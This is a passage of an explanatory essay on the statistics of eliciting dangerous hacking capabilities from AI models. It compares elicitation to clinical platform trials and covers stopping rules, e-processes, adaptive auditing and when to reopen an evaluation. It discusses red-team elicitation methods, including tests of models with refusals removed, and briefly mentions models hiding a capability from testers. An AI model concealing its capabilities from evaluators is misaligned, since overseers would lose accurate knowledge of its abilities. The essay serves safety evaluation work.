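They treat the curve as level if g is below one percentage point per tenfold increase in budget, which means the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points. Five attempts at each of AISI's 71 hacking tasks give 355 attempts per model, so one success during the last doubling leaves the curve level and two make it count as rising. Even with none, the 95% upper limit on the gain from that doubling is about 0.8 points if the attempts are independent. The rule is useful as a description, but evaluators would need many more attempts to show that a curve had levelled off.

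A curve can also be level because the budget is still far too small. If the practice network takes six million tokens to map, a model will score zero at one, two and four million. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, no model that AISI tested finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Evaluators can guard against this by estimating the necessary budget from the length of the task. Across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any model needed grew in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If a one-hour task needs three million tokens, a 20-hour task would need about 24 to 60 million. Individual tasks vary a lot around this trend, and the data include only tasks that some model has solved. Still, an evaluator who sees only failures at ten million tokens on a 20-hour task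 should suspect that the budget was too small before concluding anything about the model.

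## Adding new methods during an evaluation

An evaluator who suspects that her token budget was too small may rerun the model with a larger one, or a colleague may finish a better scaffold for her to try. Using either is like adding a treatment to a clinical trial that has already begun. Most trial protocols don't provide for this, so medical researchers who expect new treatments to keep appearing run a platform trial instead.

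### How a platform trial works

FDA's draft guidance *Master Protocols for Drug and Biological Product Development* (2026) defines a platform trial as one that evaluates multiple drugs on an ongoing basis, with drugs entering and leaving. A lasting master protocol covers what the drugs have in common, such as the hospitals, the visit schedule and the monitoring committee. Each drug has its own objectives and analysis, and often its own futility rule.

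The drug arms usually share a control group, which reduces the number of patients needed. Three separate two-arm trials with 100 patients per arm need 600 patients. A platform trial can estimate each drug's effect just as precisely with about 374, with 79 on each drug and 137 controls. The control group is larger than each drug arm because every comparison uses it. For k drugs, the most efficient ratio of controls to patients on each drug is √k to 1.

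RECOVERY, a British platform trial for patients in hospital with COVID-19, began recruiting in March 2020. According to *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*, this was only nine days after the organisers submitted the protocol. The trial first compared usual care with four drugs: lopinavir–ritonavir (an HIV treatment), hydroxychloroquine, dexamethasone (a steroid) and azithromycin (an antibiotic).

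Horby, Mafham and colleagues (2020), in *Lopinavir–ritonavir in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)*, describe how the trial closed its lopinavir–ritonavir arm. The monitoring committee reviewed the results about every two weeks and judged, without a numerical cut-off, whether the evidence on deaths was strong and precise enough to affect national and global treatment. The investigators stopped enrolling patients in the arm on 29 June 2020, when it had 1,616 patients and its control group had 3,424. Within 28 days, 23% of patients on the drug and 22% of the controls had died. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of death rates ran from 0.91 to 1.17, which excluded a reduction of more than 9%.

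Two weeks earlier, the same platform had announced that dexamethasone worked. *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective* gives a death rate ratio of 0.64 for patients on ventilators, who benefited most. RECOVERY went on to add tocilizumab, convalescent plasma and many other treatments. *Higher dose corticosteroids in hospitalised COVID-19 patients requiring ventilatory support (RECOVERY)* lists 14 treatments the trial had already reported on. Two of the later treatments, tocilizumab and baricitinib, also helped some patients with severe disease, according to *The Ethical Obligation for Research During Public Health Emergencies*.

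### Numerical rules in STAMPEDE and I-SPY 2

STAMPEDE, a British-led trial in prostate cancer, began in 2005 with hormone therapy as the control and five experimental arms. Its investigators hoped each new treatment would reduce the rate of treatment failure by 25%, a hazard ratio of 0.75. To continue recruiting, an arm needed a hazard ratio below 1.00 at the first interim look and below 0.92 at the second. Celecoxib, an anti-inflammatory drug, had a ratio of 0.94 at the second look, and in 2011 the investigators closed both arms that included it. Later that year they added an arm for abiraterone, which blocks the production of male hormones. In 2017 they reported that abiraterone had reduced the death rate by 37%.

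I-SPY 2 tests drugs that patients take before surgery for breast cancer. Its main outcome is whether any invasive cancer remains at surgery, which investigators learn within months. They sort tumours into ten overlapping groups and calculate, for each group, the predictive probability that the drug would succeed in a 300-patient phase III trial. A drug "graduates" if this probability reaches 85% in at least one group. Investigators drop it for futility if the probability falls below 10% in all ten. Each arm can recruit at most about 120 patients.

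The calculation resembles predictive power, but it predicts success in a later trial. One of the first arms to graduate added two drugs, veliparib and carboplatin, to standard chemotherapy for triple-negative breast cancer. I-SPY 2 estimated that no invasive cancer would remain in 51% of these patients, compared with 26% of controls, and that the combination had an 88% chance of success in phase III. In the phase III trial, no invasive cancer remained in 53% of patients given both drugs, 58% given carboplatin alone and 31% given neither, so carboplatin probably accounted for all of the improvement.

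Elicitation methods often combine several changes; a new scaffold, for example, may come with a better prompt and a larger token budget. If the combination succeeds, the evaluators have found the capability, whichever change was responsible. But if they want to know what to try on the next model, they should test the changes separately.

### Controls from before an arm opened

When a drug joins a platform trial late, some of the trial's control patients enrolled before the drug was available. Statisticians call them non-concurrent controls. In *Treatment-control comparisons in platform trials including non-concurrent controls*, Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues (2026) note that using them may increase a trial's power. For example, with 100 patients on the drug and 100 concurrent controls, adding 200 non-concurrent controls reduces the standard error of the comparison by about 18%.

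Comparing a new drug with patients recruited before it was added can mislead, because conditions change. Suppose deaths under usual care fall from 30% in spring to 20% in autumn because doctors have learned to manage the disease. A useless drug is added to the trial in autumn, and 20% of the patients who receive it die. If half of the controls date from spring and half from autumn, the control death rate is 25%, so the drug appears to prevent a fifth of deaths. Recruiting more patients in the same proportions would make this false result look more convincing.

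The FDA therefore recommends that the main comparison use only controls who could have been assigned to the drug. For abiraterone, the STAMPEDE trial compared 960 men on the drug with 957 controls from the same period, although it had been recruiting controls for six years before the abiraterone arm opened. The restriction also excludes patients who enrol during the same period but can't take the drug. In RECOVERY, only 66% of the patients who enrolled while the lopinavir–ritonavir arm was open were eligible for it, and the comparison left out the rest.

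The FDA says older controls may be justifiable in rare circumstances, such as when a disease has too few patients. Sponsors should agree on this with the agency before the trial starts, so they can't add older data after seeing a poor control result. They should also adjust for calendar time and repeat the analysis with only current controls. The agency warns that bias can remain after adjustment.

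### Errors in one arm or across the platform

A platform trial that tests many useless drugs will eventually produce a false positive. The FDA doesn't generally recommend a stricter standard for each drug to compensate, because nobody would adjust for the number of drugs if each had its own trial. It makes an exception for closely related treatments, such as several doses of one drug.

Sharing a control group makes false positives more likely to occur together. If three useless drugs each have a 2.5% chance of a false positive, separate trials produce at least one 7.3% of the time. With a shared control group the same size as each arm, this falls to about 6.3%. But the chance that all three falsely succeed rises from about 1 in 64,000 to about 1 in 600, because if the controls do unusually badly by chance, every drug looks better. The FDA notes that a larger control group reduces this risk.

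Neither the FDA nor the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has final general guidance on platform trials. The FDA's draft, issued in June 2026, replaces one from December 2023. The drug industry group PhRMA has asked for clarification on control groups, according to RAPS's *Industry, patient groups seek changes to FDA's revised master protocols guidance*. EMA's *Concept paper on platform trials* (2022) proposed to settle whether a trial should control false positives for each comparison or across the whole platform, and whether it could use non-concurrent controls. The agency hoped to adopt a paper by December 2024, but EMA's *Draft consolidated 3-year rolling work plan for the Methodology Working Party* (2025) still lists that paper as ongoing.

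### A platform for elicitation

Evaluators could copy this design fairly directly:

| Platform trial | Elicitation platform |
|---|---|
| Master protocol | Fixed estimand, tasks, scoring and safety rules |
| Patients | Attempts at the hazard tasks |
| Control group on usual care | Frozen model with a simple baseline method |
| Drug | Elicitation method |
| Futility rule for each drug | Separate stopping rule for each method |
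| New drug joins | New method starts with its count at zero |

On the practice network, an evaluator could treat the simple prompt as the baseline and each new scaffold as an arm. The evaluator could then apply Wald's test to each arm and close it after 31 straight failures.

The baseline has a smaller role in capability elicitation than usual care has in a drug trial. The evaluator can decide whether a method reaches a dangerous success rate of 10% by comparing its results with that threshold, without a control group. She uses the baseline to measure how much a new method adds and, more importantly, to check whether the test itself has changed.

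Clinical trials can't recruit the patients of spring 2020 again, but evaluators can avoid this source of drift by storing a model's weights and running the same model on the same tasks next year. The rest of the configuration may still change. A company may update the interface through which outside evaluators reach the model, or a new version of a hacking tool may behave differently. Someone may post a solution to one of the tasks online, where the model can find it. A certificate in the practice network may expire, so an attack that used to work fails.

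Evaluators should therefore rerun the baseline whenever they add an arm. They should include some easier tasks, because a baseline that succeeds 1% of the time is almost useless for detecting a fault. Even when everything works, it has a 37% chance of failing a hundred times in a row. On an easier task where it normally succeeds half the time, the chance of ten failures in a row is only about one in a thousand. If the easier tasks reveal a change, evaluators should repeat the affected attempts rather than adjust the old results statistically. Trial investigators can't repeat attempts, but evaluators often can with few resources.

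The FDA doesn't adjust across drugs because different drugs raise different questions. That reason doesn't apply to elicitation methods, since every method in an evaluation bears on the same question about the same model. In that respect they are more like doses of one drug. Wald's test has about a 2% chance of a false alarm when the true rate is 1%. If evaluators try ten methods with that true rate and report the capability as present when any of them passes, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 18%.

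Adding methods doesn't raise the risk of missing a capability, because evaluators report absence only if every method fails. If one of the ten methods has a true success rate of 10% and the other nine are useless, evaluators will miss the capability only if the working method fails its own test, which has a 5% chance.

### The best of many methods

The method that scores highest among many usually looks better than it is. If ten methods each have a 5% chance of succeeding on each attempt, and evaluators make a hundred attempts with each, the highest observed success rate will be 8.6% on average. The chance that at least one method scores 10% or more is about 25%, compared with 3% for a single method. An evaluator who reported the best score would often raise a false alarm.

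Platform trials have the same problem. Neratinib, a breast cancer drug, needed a predictive probability of 85% to graduate from I-SPY 2. Once all the outcomes were in, its probability had fallen to 79%. Investigators had stopped recruiting when the results looked especially good, so some decline was likely.

The remedy is to test the winning method again and use only the new results to estimate its success rate. New attempts at the same tasks correct for luck, but only held-back tasks can show whether the engineers have fitted the method to the tasks they developed it on.

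Retesting each of ten methods, so that each has to pass Wald's test twice, reduces the chance of a false alarm from 18% to about 0.4%. It also raises the chance of missing a real capability, because a method with a true rate of 10% can fail either test. Its risk of being missed rises from 5% to almost 10%. Evaluators can keep the total near 5% by allowing about 2.5% at each stage, but this requires more attempts.

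Testing too few methods causes the opposite error. If a fifth of all plausible methods would work and a team picked three at random, there would be a 51% chance that none of the three worked. With ten methods, the chance would be 11%. Real teams don't pick at random, and the statistics become harder when they choose each method based on how the last one did. Still, trying many methods and retesting the promising ones seems better than keeping the list short to avoid false alarms.

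### Closing a method and closing an evaluation

The RECOVERY trial closed its lopinavir–ritonavir arm after results showed that the treatment didn't help patients in hospital with COVID-19. Other drugs could still work, so the trial kept recruiting patients to test them. Similarly, when one elicitation method fails, the model may still have the capability.

Closing an arm doesn't always settle whether the treatment works. In STAMPEDE, the 95% interval for celecoxib's hazard ratio ran from 0.74 to 1.20, so it just included the 0.75 that the investigators had hoped for. They closed the arm because the patients were more useful elsewhere. In RECOVERY, by contrast, the interval excluded any large benefit. Evaluators should record whether they dropped a method because the results ruled it out or because they wanted to use the resources elsewhere. If they drop a scaffold after ten failures to save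 money, its success rate could still be as high as 26%, so they shouldn't list it as ruled out.

A platform trial can stay open for years, but a developer eventually has to decide whether to release its model. The evaluators then have to close the evaluation, even though better methods will probably appear later.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews such methods and estimates, for each one, how much more training compute would have produced the same gain. Most of the gains were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. The methods usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

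Those estimates come from models that are now several generations old. In 2024, Project Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on one set of memory bugs about fourteenfold. AISI found in 2026 that a larger token budget alone lengthened the strongest models' time horizons on hacking tasks about sevenfold. These figures are in different units, so they don't show whether the gains are growing. They may also overstate the gain from a typical new method, because researchers tend to publish the methods that worked, on tasks that suit those methods. But even a much smaller gain could take a model past a threshold if its earlier result was close to it.

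### What should reopen an evaluation

Evaluators can allow for this by making their conclusion dated and conditional. For the practice network, it might read:

> Between 1 and 30 April 2026, this version of the model, with its refusals removed, did not break into the practice network using any of the nine listed methods. Each method had 100 valid attempts of up to 50 million tokens, enough to exclude with 95% confidence that its success rate was above 3%. The conclusion does not cover other methods or larger budgets. It expires on 31 October 2026, or earlier if a listed reopening condition is met.

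One such condition would be the publication of a new method. Reopening for every new prompt would be impractical, so the evaluators could require a minimum improvement on similar public tasks. In this example, a method would have to more than triple a 3% success rate to reach the dangerous 10%. A published scaffold that typically improves success by a fifth would not justify reopening, but one like Project Naptime would. If the model has been failing because it lacks an essential tool, though, the size of the improvement on other tasks is not a reliable guide. A method that gives the model something entirely new therefore deserves at least a short test, however small its reported gains.

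Evaluators should also reopen the evaluation when the attackers they have in mind can afford a larger budget. They could specify in advance that they will test again whenever those attackers can afford twice the original budget.

The most urgent reason to reopen the evaluation would be that someone else has elicited the capability from the same model, such as another team or a criminal using it in a real attack. The evaluators should try to reproduce the success on the stored weights. If they can, their earlier conclusion may still be correct for the nine methods they tried, but the developer can no longer rely on it. Success with a different model of similar ability is weaker evidence, but it may still suggest a method worth adding.

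This works only if somebody is responsible for watching for these events and can require a new test. If the evaluators have kept the weights, tasks and software, they need only run the new method and recheck the baseline. If the developer has changed the model, the old results describe a different model, so the evaluators will also have to repeat the most important closed methods.

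## Stopping a search whose next step depends on the last

Evaluators can close each arm of an elicitation platform separately because each method has its own fixed test. In many real searches, however, each step depends on the result of the last. For example, an engineer reads a failed transcript, sees that the model lost track of its open connections, gives it a notes file and tries again on a different network. She stops when she runs out of ideas, time or money.

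Ordinary sequential boundaries don't cover this kind of search. Statisticians calculate them for one fixed quantity and usually for a planned total of data, and the engineer has neither a fixed quantity nor a planned total. If she keeps moving to whichever task looks most promising, her results determine the mix of tests, so her overall success rate doesn't describe the model's performance on any set of tasks she could name. Massiani, Schulze and Mollenhauer (2026) note in *Asymptotic e-processes* that classical guarantees also depend on choosing the stopping rule before the data arrive, a condition that people routinely break.

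### Betting against a hypothesis

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that remains valid however the evaluator decides when to stop. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains it as a betting game. Suppose an evaluator wants to show that the simple prompt succeeds less than 10% of the time on the practice network. Her null hypothesis is that it succeeds at least 10% of the time. She starts with one unit of money and, before each attempt, bets 90% of her money that the attempt will fail. A failure multiplies her money by 1.1, and a success by 0.1.

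If the true success rate is p, each bet multiplies her wealth by 1.1 − p on average. Under the null hypothesis, p is at least 0.1, so she can't expect to make a profit. If p is 0.01, she gains 9% per bet on average. Her wealth is the e-process, and the larger it grows, the stronger the evidence against the null.

By *Ville's inequality*, the chance that her wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20 if the null is true. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) traces the inequality to Ville's 1939 doctoral thesis. Suppose she stops as soon as she has 20. Her average wealth on stopping can't be more than 1, but if she reached 20 more than 5% of the time, those occasions alone would push the average above 1. She can therefore reject the null at the 5% level whenever she reaches 20, however often she has looked. Reaching 20 takes 32 straight failures, one more than in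 Wald's test.

She can change her bet before any attempt, as long as the bet has no expected profit under the null. If she bets everything on failure, she reaches 20 after 29 straight failures, but a single success leaves her with nothing. If she never bets, her wealth stays at 1 and she learns nothing. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) similarly warn in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* that a valid e-process can have no power.

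She can also switch methods and keep her wealth, but this changes the hypothesis she is betting against. If the simple prompt fails 16 times and a new scaffold then fails 16 times, her wealth passes 20. She can then reject only the hypothesis that both methods succeed at least 10% of the time.

Pooling works better for showing that a capability is present. She can bet against the hypothesis that no method succeeds more than 1% of the time, and carry her winnings from one method to the next. If she reaches 20, she can conclude that at least one method beats 1%. To find out which, she can keep a separate pot for each method. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) keeps a separate pot for each of a model's competing answers to a question, so the evidence for one answer is kept when another takes the lead.

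The drawback of this flexibility is that e-processes often lose substantial power when the maximum sample size is fixed, as Holmes and Walker note. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that an analyst who commits to a maximum can lower the boundary. If the evaluator commits to at most 50 attempts, she can lower hers from 20 to 15.8 and stop after 29 straight failures with the original bet. But if she then continues to attempt 55, her chance of wrongly rejecting the null rises to about 5.7%.

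### An audit with two null hypotheses

Testers often check an AI system on only 10 to 50 cases, choosing each one based on earlier results. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses e-processes to work out what such a test can show. It defines a failure mode as a subgroup that makes up at least a minimum share of all inputs and on which the system's average score is below a threshold, q. At each step, an auditor (a person or a program) picks a subgroup, draws a random case from it and scores the system's answer.

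The auditor bets against two null hypotheses at once:

| | Model's null | Auditor's null |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | No failure mode exists | By test m, the auditor's strategy will have settled on failing subgroups and will pick only those from then on |
| The auditor wins money when | The system answers wrongly | The system answers correctly |
| Betting starts | At the first test | At test m |
| If the auditor rejects it | The system has a failure mode | The system passes this audit |

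Suppose the threshold is 85% correct. The auditor might bet against the model's null using the odds for a system that is right 70% of the time. Each wrong answer then doubles the money (0.30/0.15) and each right one reduces it by 18% (0.70/0.85), so five wrong answers in a row take it past 20. The auditor might bet against its own null using the odds for a system that is right 95% of the time. Each right answer then adds 12% and each wrong one takes away two-thirds, so passing 20 takes 27 right answers in a row.

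These fixed odds are the simplest version. In a more flexible version, the auditor updates the odds using earlier results. For the model's null, the auditor can also divide its initial stake among many possible starting points, so that it doesn't lose everything while still learning where the system fails.

The number m is the auditor's budget for finding a failure mode. Zhou and colleagues prove that the auditor has to wait until test m, because before then no anytime-valid test of the auditor's null can have more power than its permitted error rate. A strategy that will find a failure mode at test m and one that never will can pick the same subgroups up to test m − 1, so the auditor can't use the data from those tests to tell them apart. At a futility look halfway through a trial, by contrast, investigators can usually assume that the treatment will affect later patients much as it affected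 earlier ones. The early results of a search don't limit what it may find later unless someone adds an assumption.

The two nulls can't both be true, because a strategy can't settle on a failing subgroup if none exists. The auditor can therefore allow each test a 5% error rate without raising the overall rate above 5%. Both nulls are false if a failing subgroup exists and the strategy misses it.

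Zhou and colleagues' main theorem states when this gap disappears. They call a strategy *asymptotically consistent* if, whenever a failure mode exists, the average score of the subgroups it picks converges to a value below q. With such a strategy, the two nulls become exact opposites as m grows without limit. The proof has two steps:

- If the strategy settles on a failing subgroup, that subgroup is a failure mode, so the model's null is false. This is true of any strategy.
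- If a failure mode exists, a consistent strategy eventually settles on failing subgroups, so the auditor's null is true for a large enough m.

Zhou and colleagues say their paired limits generalise the efficacy and futility boundaries in clinical trials, citing work by Pocock and by O'Brien and Fleming. Their limits concern every subgroup above the minimum share, not just the average effect in the whole population as in trials.

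### How the audit performed

The main experiment used 448 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Zhou and colleagues simulated the system's right and wrong answers, so they knew where it failed. The threshold was 85%, and they set the system's chemistry accuracy to 25–40% in the worst case, 60–77% in the mildest, and 92–96% when it had no failure mode. The adaptive auditor trained small neural networks on the results so far to predict which questions the system would get wrong. Zhou and colleagues ran 100 audits per setting, each with up to 250 questions, m set to 40 and a permitted error rate of 5%.

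No method reported a failure mode when there was none. Among the adaptive audits, the one that updated its odds and spread its stake over starting points detected failure modes most often. An auditor that knew in advance where the system failed could finish in 15 to 25 questions.

Auditors that fixed their sampling plan in advance often passed systems that had a failure mode. Zhou and colleagues consider these passes mathematically correct, since the system did pass that particular audit, but warn that people may mistake them for evidence of robustness. The adaptive auditors needed substantially more questions to pass a sound system, because they were better at finding its weakest areas. Setting m to 10 or 70 gave similar results.

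They also audited a real system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and 11 fell below the threshold of 83%. In 40 audits of up to 400 cases each, the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the worst categories. The version that did best in the main experiment again had more power than every other auditor except one that already knew which categories were weak.

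### From subgroups to elicitation methods

Evaluators could adapt this audit by replacing subgroups with elicitation methods. On the practice network, the model's null hypothesis would be that no method reaches a 10% success rate. The auditor's null would be that the team's search will have settled on a method that reaches this rate by attempt m.

Zhou and colleagues' auditor can achieve consistency because it searches a fixed population of inputs in which every failure mode has a minimum share. If that share is 5%, 59 random cases have a 95% chance of including at least one from the failing subgroup. Elicitation lacks this basis for consistency because its methods have no fixed population and no minimum share. One prompt in a billion might work, or the model might need a tool that nobody has built. A developer's framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lists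 fine-tuning, multi-agent setups, prompt optimisation and "whichever tools and plugins will maximize its performance".

Zhou and colleagues make a weaker claim when the auditor has to generate test cases rather than draw them from real data. If such an audit finds no failure mode, the result applies to the generator's version of the population, which may differ from the real one.

Rejecting the auditor's null would therefore show that this team's search had failed, but the capability could still be present. Strictly, it would show only that at least one method the team used from attempt m onward has a success rate below 10%, which could happen if the team found a good method early and then switched to a worse one.

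How reassuring a failed search is depends on how likely it was to succeed. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compares q₁, the chance that a procedure elicits harm from a dangerous model, with q₀, the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. A failed search multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). If q₀ is 10%, a failed search cuts the odds to one-ninth of their earlier value when q₁ is 90%, but only to eight-ninths when q₁ is 20%. Positive controls can give a rough idea of q₁, but only for known ways of hiding a capability.

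### When the useful step is to build something

A team might also stop because none of the experiments it could run now seems likely to reveal much. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) supports this approach in a narrow setting. It studied bursts of stop signals from agents on ExploitBench, the test of writing attacks for known flaws. Each run was divided into context segments, which end when the software condenses the transcript or the run finishes. After the first burst, 96.1% of DeepSeek's segments and 99.6% of MiMo's showed no further gain in capability. These results are a good reason to end the current segment, but not the whole search.

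Hassoon and Dredze (2026) prove in *Capability-Gated Planning* that choosing experiments by how much they will soon reveal can fail badly when the valuable step is building a new instrument. In their simplest example, a planner has to answer a yes-or-no question. It can use a weak probe at a cost of 1, or build a chain of tools ending in a probe that gives the exact answer. Building the tools reveals nothing about the question.

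Suppose the weak probe is right 51% of the time, and the exact probe requires two tools that each take 3 units of budget to build. Building both tools and using the exact probe once takes 7 units. Becoming 95% sure with the weak probe takes about 3,300 uses on average, but a planner that looks only one step ahead will still choose it every time.

The proof compares the first build with an action that uses the same resources and does nothing. If the chain is longer than the planner's horizon, the exact probe lies beyond that horizon, so neither action yields any information within it. The planner must therefore value them equally, and it ranks any probe that reveals something above both. It never makes the first build, so it never gets close enough for the benefit of finishing the chain to fall within its horizon. As the weak probe gets weaker, the resources it uses grow without limit, while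 those needed for building stay the same.

In a second example, there is a 10% chance that the weak probe is wired backwards, so that it favours the wrong answer throughout. The planner's confidence then can't rise above 90%, however often it uses the probe. If the planner stops when the available experiments would yield too little information, it will stop before reaching its 95% target, even though two builds and one exact probe would have settled the question.

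The result depends on several conditions:

- The planner looks a fixed number of steps ahead and values an action only by its cost and the information it would bring within that horizon.
- The chain of builds is longer than the horizon.
- Building reveals nothing about the question.
- In the stopping example, the planner never builds when a build ties with another action.
- The final probe is exact. With a noisy one, the permanent failure in the stopping example becomes a large but finite extra cost.

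In simulations with a two-tool chain, Hassoon and Dredze's planner, which estimates the cost of building what it needs, reached its target in all 100 test worlds at an average cost of 9.2. A second planner, which always chose the next step that gave the most information per unit of cost, failed in all 100 with a budget of 30. Making the weak probe much stronger let the second planner succeed every time. Hassoon and Dredze designed these worlds to expose the problem and don't claim that real research often resembles them.

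The conditions fit elicitation fairly well. More attempts with the simple prompt correspond to the weak probe, and evaluators learn nothing about the model from a scaffold that takes two weeks to build until someone runs it. Human engineers are less short-sighted than the planner, since they build scaffolds all the time. The risk is greater with a formal stopping rule that counts only the experiments a team can already run. Before using one, evaluators should list the tools they could build and what each would take to build. Hassoon and Dredze's planner does this well partly because it receives a map of which tools unlock which experiments, whereas evaluators usually have to guess.

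### A prior from past discoveries

The best reply is that evaluators can learn from how often new methods have overturned earlier findings. In economics, Weitzman's "Pandora's box" model gives a rule for stopping a costly search when the searcher knows the distribution of possible rewards. Hassoon and Dredze point out that every box in the classical model can be opened from the start, so the model has no equivalent of inventing a new method. But evaluators could still use a record of past inventions to estimate how often a new method overturns earlier findings.

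Suppose 40 earlier evaluations concluded that a capability was absent, and within a year someone elicited it from six of the models. That suggests such a conclusion has a 15% chance of being overturned within a year, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 29%. If discoveries arrive at a steady rate, the chance is about 8% over six months. A developer willing to accept a 5% chance would have to repeat the evaluation after just under four months.

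To collect such data, someone would have to store old models and regularly try new methods on them, including methods that seem unlikely to work. They would also have to record both failures and successes, how much effort each search took, and how close each model had been to the threshold. Hassoon and Dredze suggest a similar exercise for science, which would test whether a method can rediscover a known result using only the evidence available at the time.

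The estimate would be unreliable even with good records. If nobody had retested half of the 40 models, the rate among the rest would be 30% rather than 15%. One new scaffold might also account for all six reversals, which would make them a single discovery. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be too sensitive to share, so a public record might lack the most relevant cases. The rate could also change as models improve or more people search.

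Using an estimated rate in an e-process creates another problem, because small errors compound. Suppose an error in the estimate lets the evaluator gain 1% per bet on average even though the null is true. After 300 bets, her average wealth would be almost 20 times what she started with. Massiani and colleagues show that an approximate guarantee can still hold if she limits how long she monitors, and that a better estimate allows a longer limit.

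A prior of this kind is most useful for deciding when to test again. If the chance that someone will overturn a finding that a capability is absent is a steady 15% a year, the chance over five years is about 56%. A developer that publishes the weights has to accept most of that risk on the day of release.

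## Raising effort when results are near the threshold

Evaluators with limited time may want to work hardest on models that score just below a capability threshold. If a 10% success rate is dangerous and a model reaches 6%, a modest improvement in elicitation could change the conclusion. Trial investigators do something similar in sample-size re-estimation, where they use interim data to decide how many more patients to recruit.

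### Adding patients to a trial in progress

The less controversial kind of re-estimation corrects a wrong guess about how much patients vary. Jennison (2024), in *Group Sequential Designs and Sample Size Re-estimation*, gives the usual formula for the number of patients per arm. With a one-sided false positive rate of 2.5% and 80% power, it is

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)²/δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and δ is the effect the investigators hope to detect. For a schizophrenia drug that improves a symptom score by 2 points, with a standard deviation of 7.5, they need 221 patients per arm. If the standard deviation turns out to be 9, they need 318. They can estimate it without knowing which patients received which drug, and the false positive rate hardly changes.

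Evaluators could adjust for invalid attempts in the same way. If they need 100 valid attempts and the model refuses 30% of the time, they should plan for about 143 attempts. They can work this out without looking at how many attempts succeeded.

Adding patients because the treatment effect looks smaller than expected is more contentious. Mehta and Pocock (2011), in *Adaptive increase in sample size when interim results are promising*, argue that it lets a sponsor start with a small trial and increase the investment in stages. One of their examples is a 442-patient trial comparing a new schizophrenia drug with an existing one. The trial has 80% power if the new drug is 2 points better, but only 61% if it is 1.6 points better, the smallest improvement that would matter clinically.

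The investigators look at the results once 208 patients have completed 26 weeks of treatment. They calculate conditional power, assuming that the effect seen so far will continue, and use it to place the trial in one of three zones:

| Zone | Conditional power | Total number of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable | Below 36.5% | 442, as planned |
| Promising | 36.5% to 80% | Enough to raise conditional power to 80%, up to 884 |
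| Favourable | 80% or more | 442, as planned |

### Why the increase doesn't add false positives

Take a simpler trial, with half the data in, a z-score of 1.5 and a one-sided false positive rate of 2.5%. Suppose the investigators make the second stage r times as large as planned. The second stage alone will produce its own z-score, Z₂. The conventional final z-score weights all patients equally, so it is (1.5 + √r × Z₂)/√(1 + r). For this to exceed 1.96, Z₂ must exceed

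(1.96√(1 + r) − 1.5)/√r

If the current trend continues, Z₂ will average 1.5√r. Conditional power is the chance that it exceeds the required value:

| Size of second stage | Z₂ required | Average Z₂ on current trend | Conditional power | Chance of success if the drug is useless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 1.27 | 1.50 | 59% | 10.2% |
| 2 times | 1.34 | 2.12 | 78% | 9.0% |
| 3 times | 1.40 | 2.60 | 88.5% | 8.1% |
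| 3.2 times | 1.41 | 2.68 | 90% | 8.0% |

To reach 90%, the investigators need a second stage about 3.2 times as large as planned, which makes the whole trial 2.1 times its planned size. If they can at most double the trial, they can reach only 88.5%.

As the last column shows, every increase in the table makes a false positive less likely. A useless drug with a z-score of 1.5 has been lucky so far, and more patients dilute that luck. If the investigators add patients only when doing so makes a false positive less likely, the overall false positive rate can't rise above 2.5%.

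With a z-score of 1, the opposite happens. A useless drug then has a 3.8% chance of success if the trial keeps its planned size, but 4.6% if the investigators double it, because the extra patients give the drug another chance to succeed by luck. Chen, DeMets and Lan showed in 2004 that any increase is safe once conditional power exceeds 50%. In 2008, Gao, Ware and Mehta showed that increases can also be safe at lower conditional power if they are large enough. For a trial that can double in size after a halfway look, the lower limit is about 36%.

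That condition makes the maximum size important. With a z-score of 1.3, doubling the trial lowers the chance of a false positive from 7.1% to 6.5%, but enlarging the second stage by only a fifth raises it very slightly. Edwards, Walters and colleagues (2020), in *A systematic review of the “promising zone” design*, warn that investigators who lower the maximum after the trial has begun can inflate the false positive rate.

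Investigators can avoid these limits by fixing the weight of each stage in advance. If they give the two stages equal weight, the final z-score is (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2, whatever the size of the second stage. The false positive rate is then 2.5% however they choose that size. In the example, 90% conditional power requires a second stage 2.9 times the planned size, instead of 3.2 times. But each second-stage patient then counts for only about 59% as much as a first-stage patient. Mehta prefers the conventional statistic partly because it gives every patient the same weight.

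### The case against the promising zone

In the schizophrenia trial, according to Jennison, the rule raises the power to detect a 1.6-point improvement only from 61% to 66%, when the investigators wanted 80%. The trial uses about 499 patients on average with the rule, but an ordinary trial with 490 has the same power. The investigators would need about 690 patients to reach 80%.

The promising zone is too narrow to help much. It covers estimated improvements from about 1.2 to 1.8 points, and the estimate for a drug with a true effect of 1.6 falls there only about 23% of the time. About 36% of the time, the estimate falls in the unfavourable zone, where the investigators add no patients. The number of added patients also jumps from 0 to 442 as the estimate crosses 1.22 points.

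The rule is so sensitive because it uses the interim estimate twice, as the result so far and as the assumed effect in future patients. Emerson, Levin and Emerson criticised this way of calculating conditional power in *Comments on 'Adaptive increase in sample size when interim results are promising'* (2011). The statistician Ekkehard Glimm also criticised it. Halfway through a trial, the promising zone runs from a z-score of about 1.2 to 1.8, and chance alone commonly moves a z-score by 1 in either direction.

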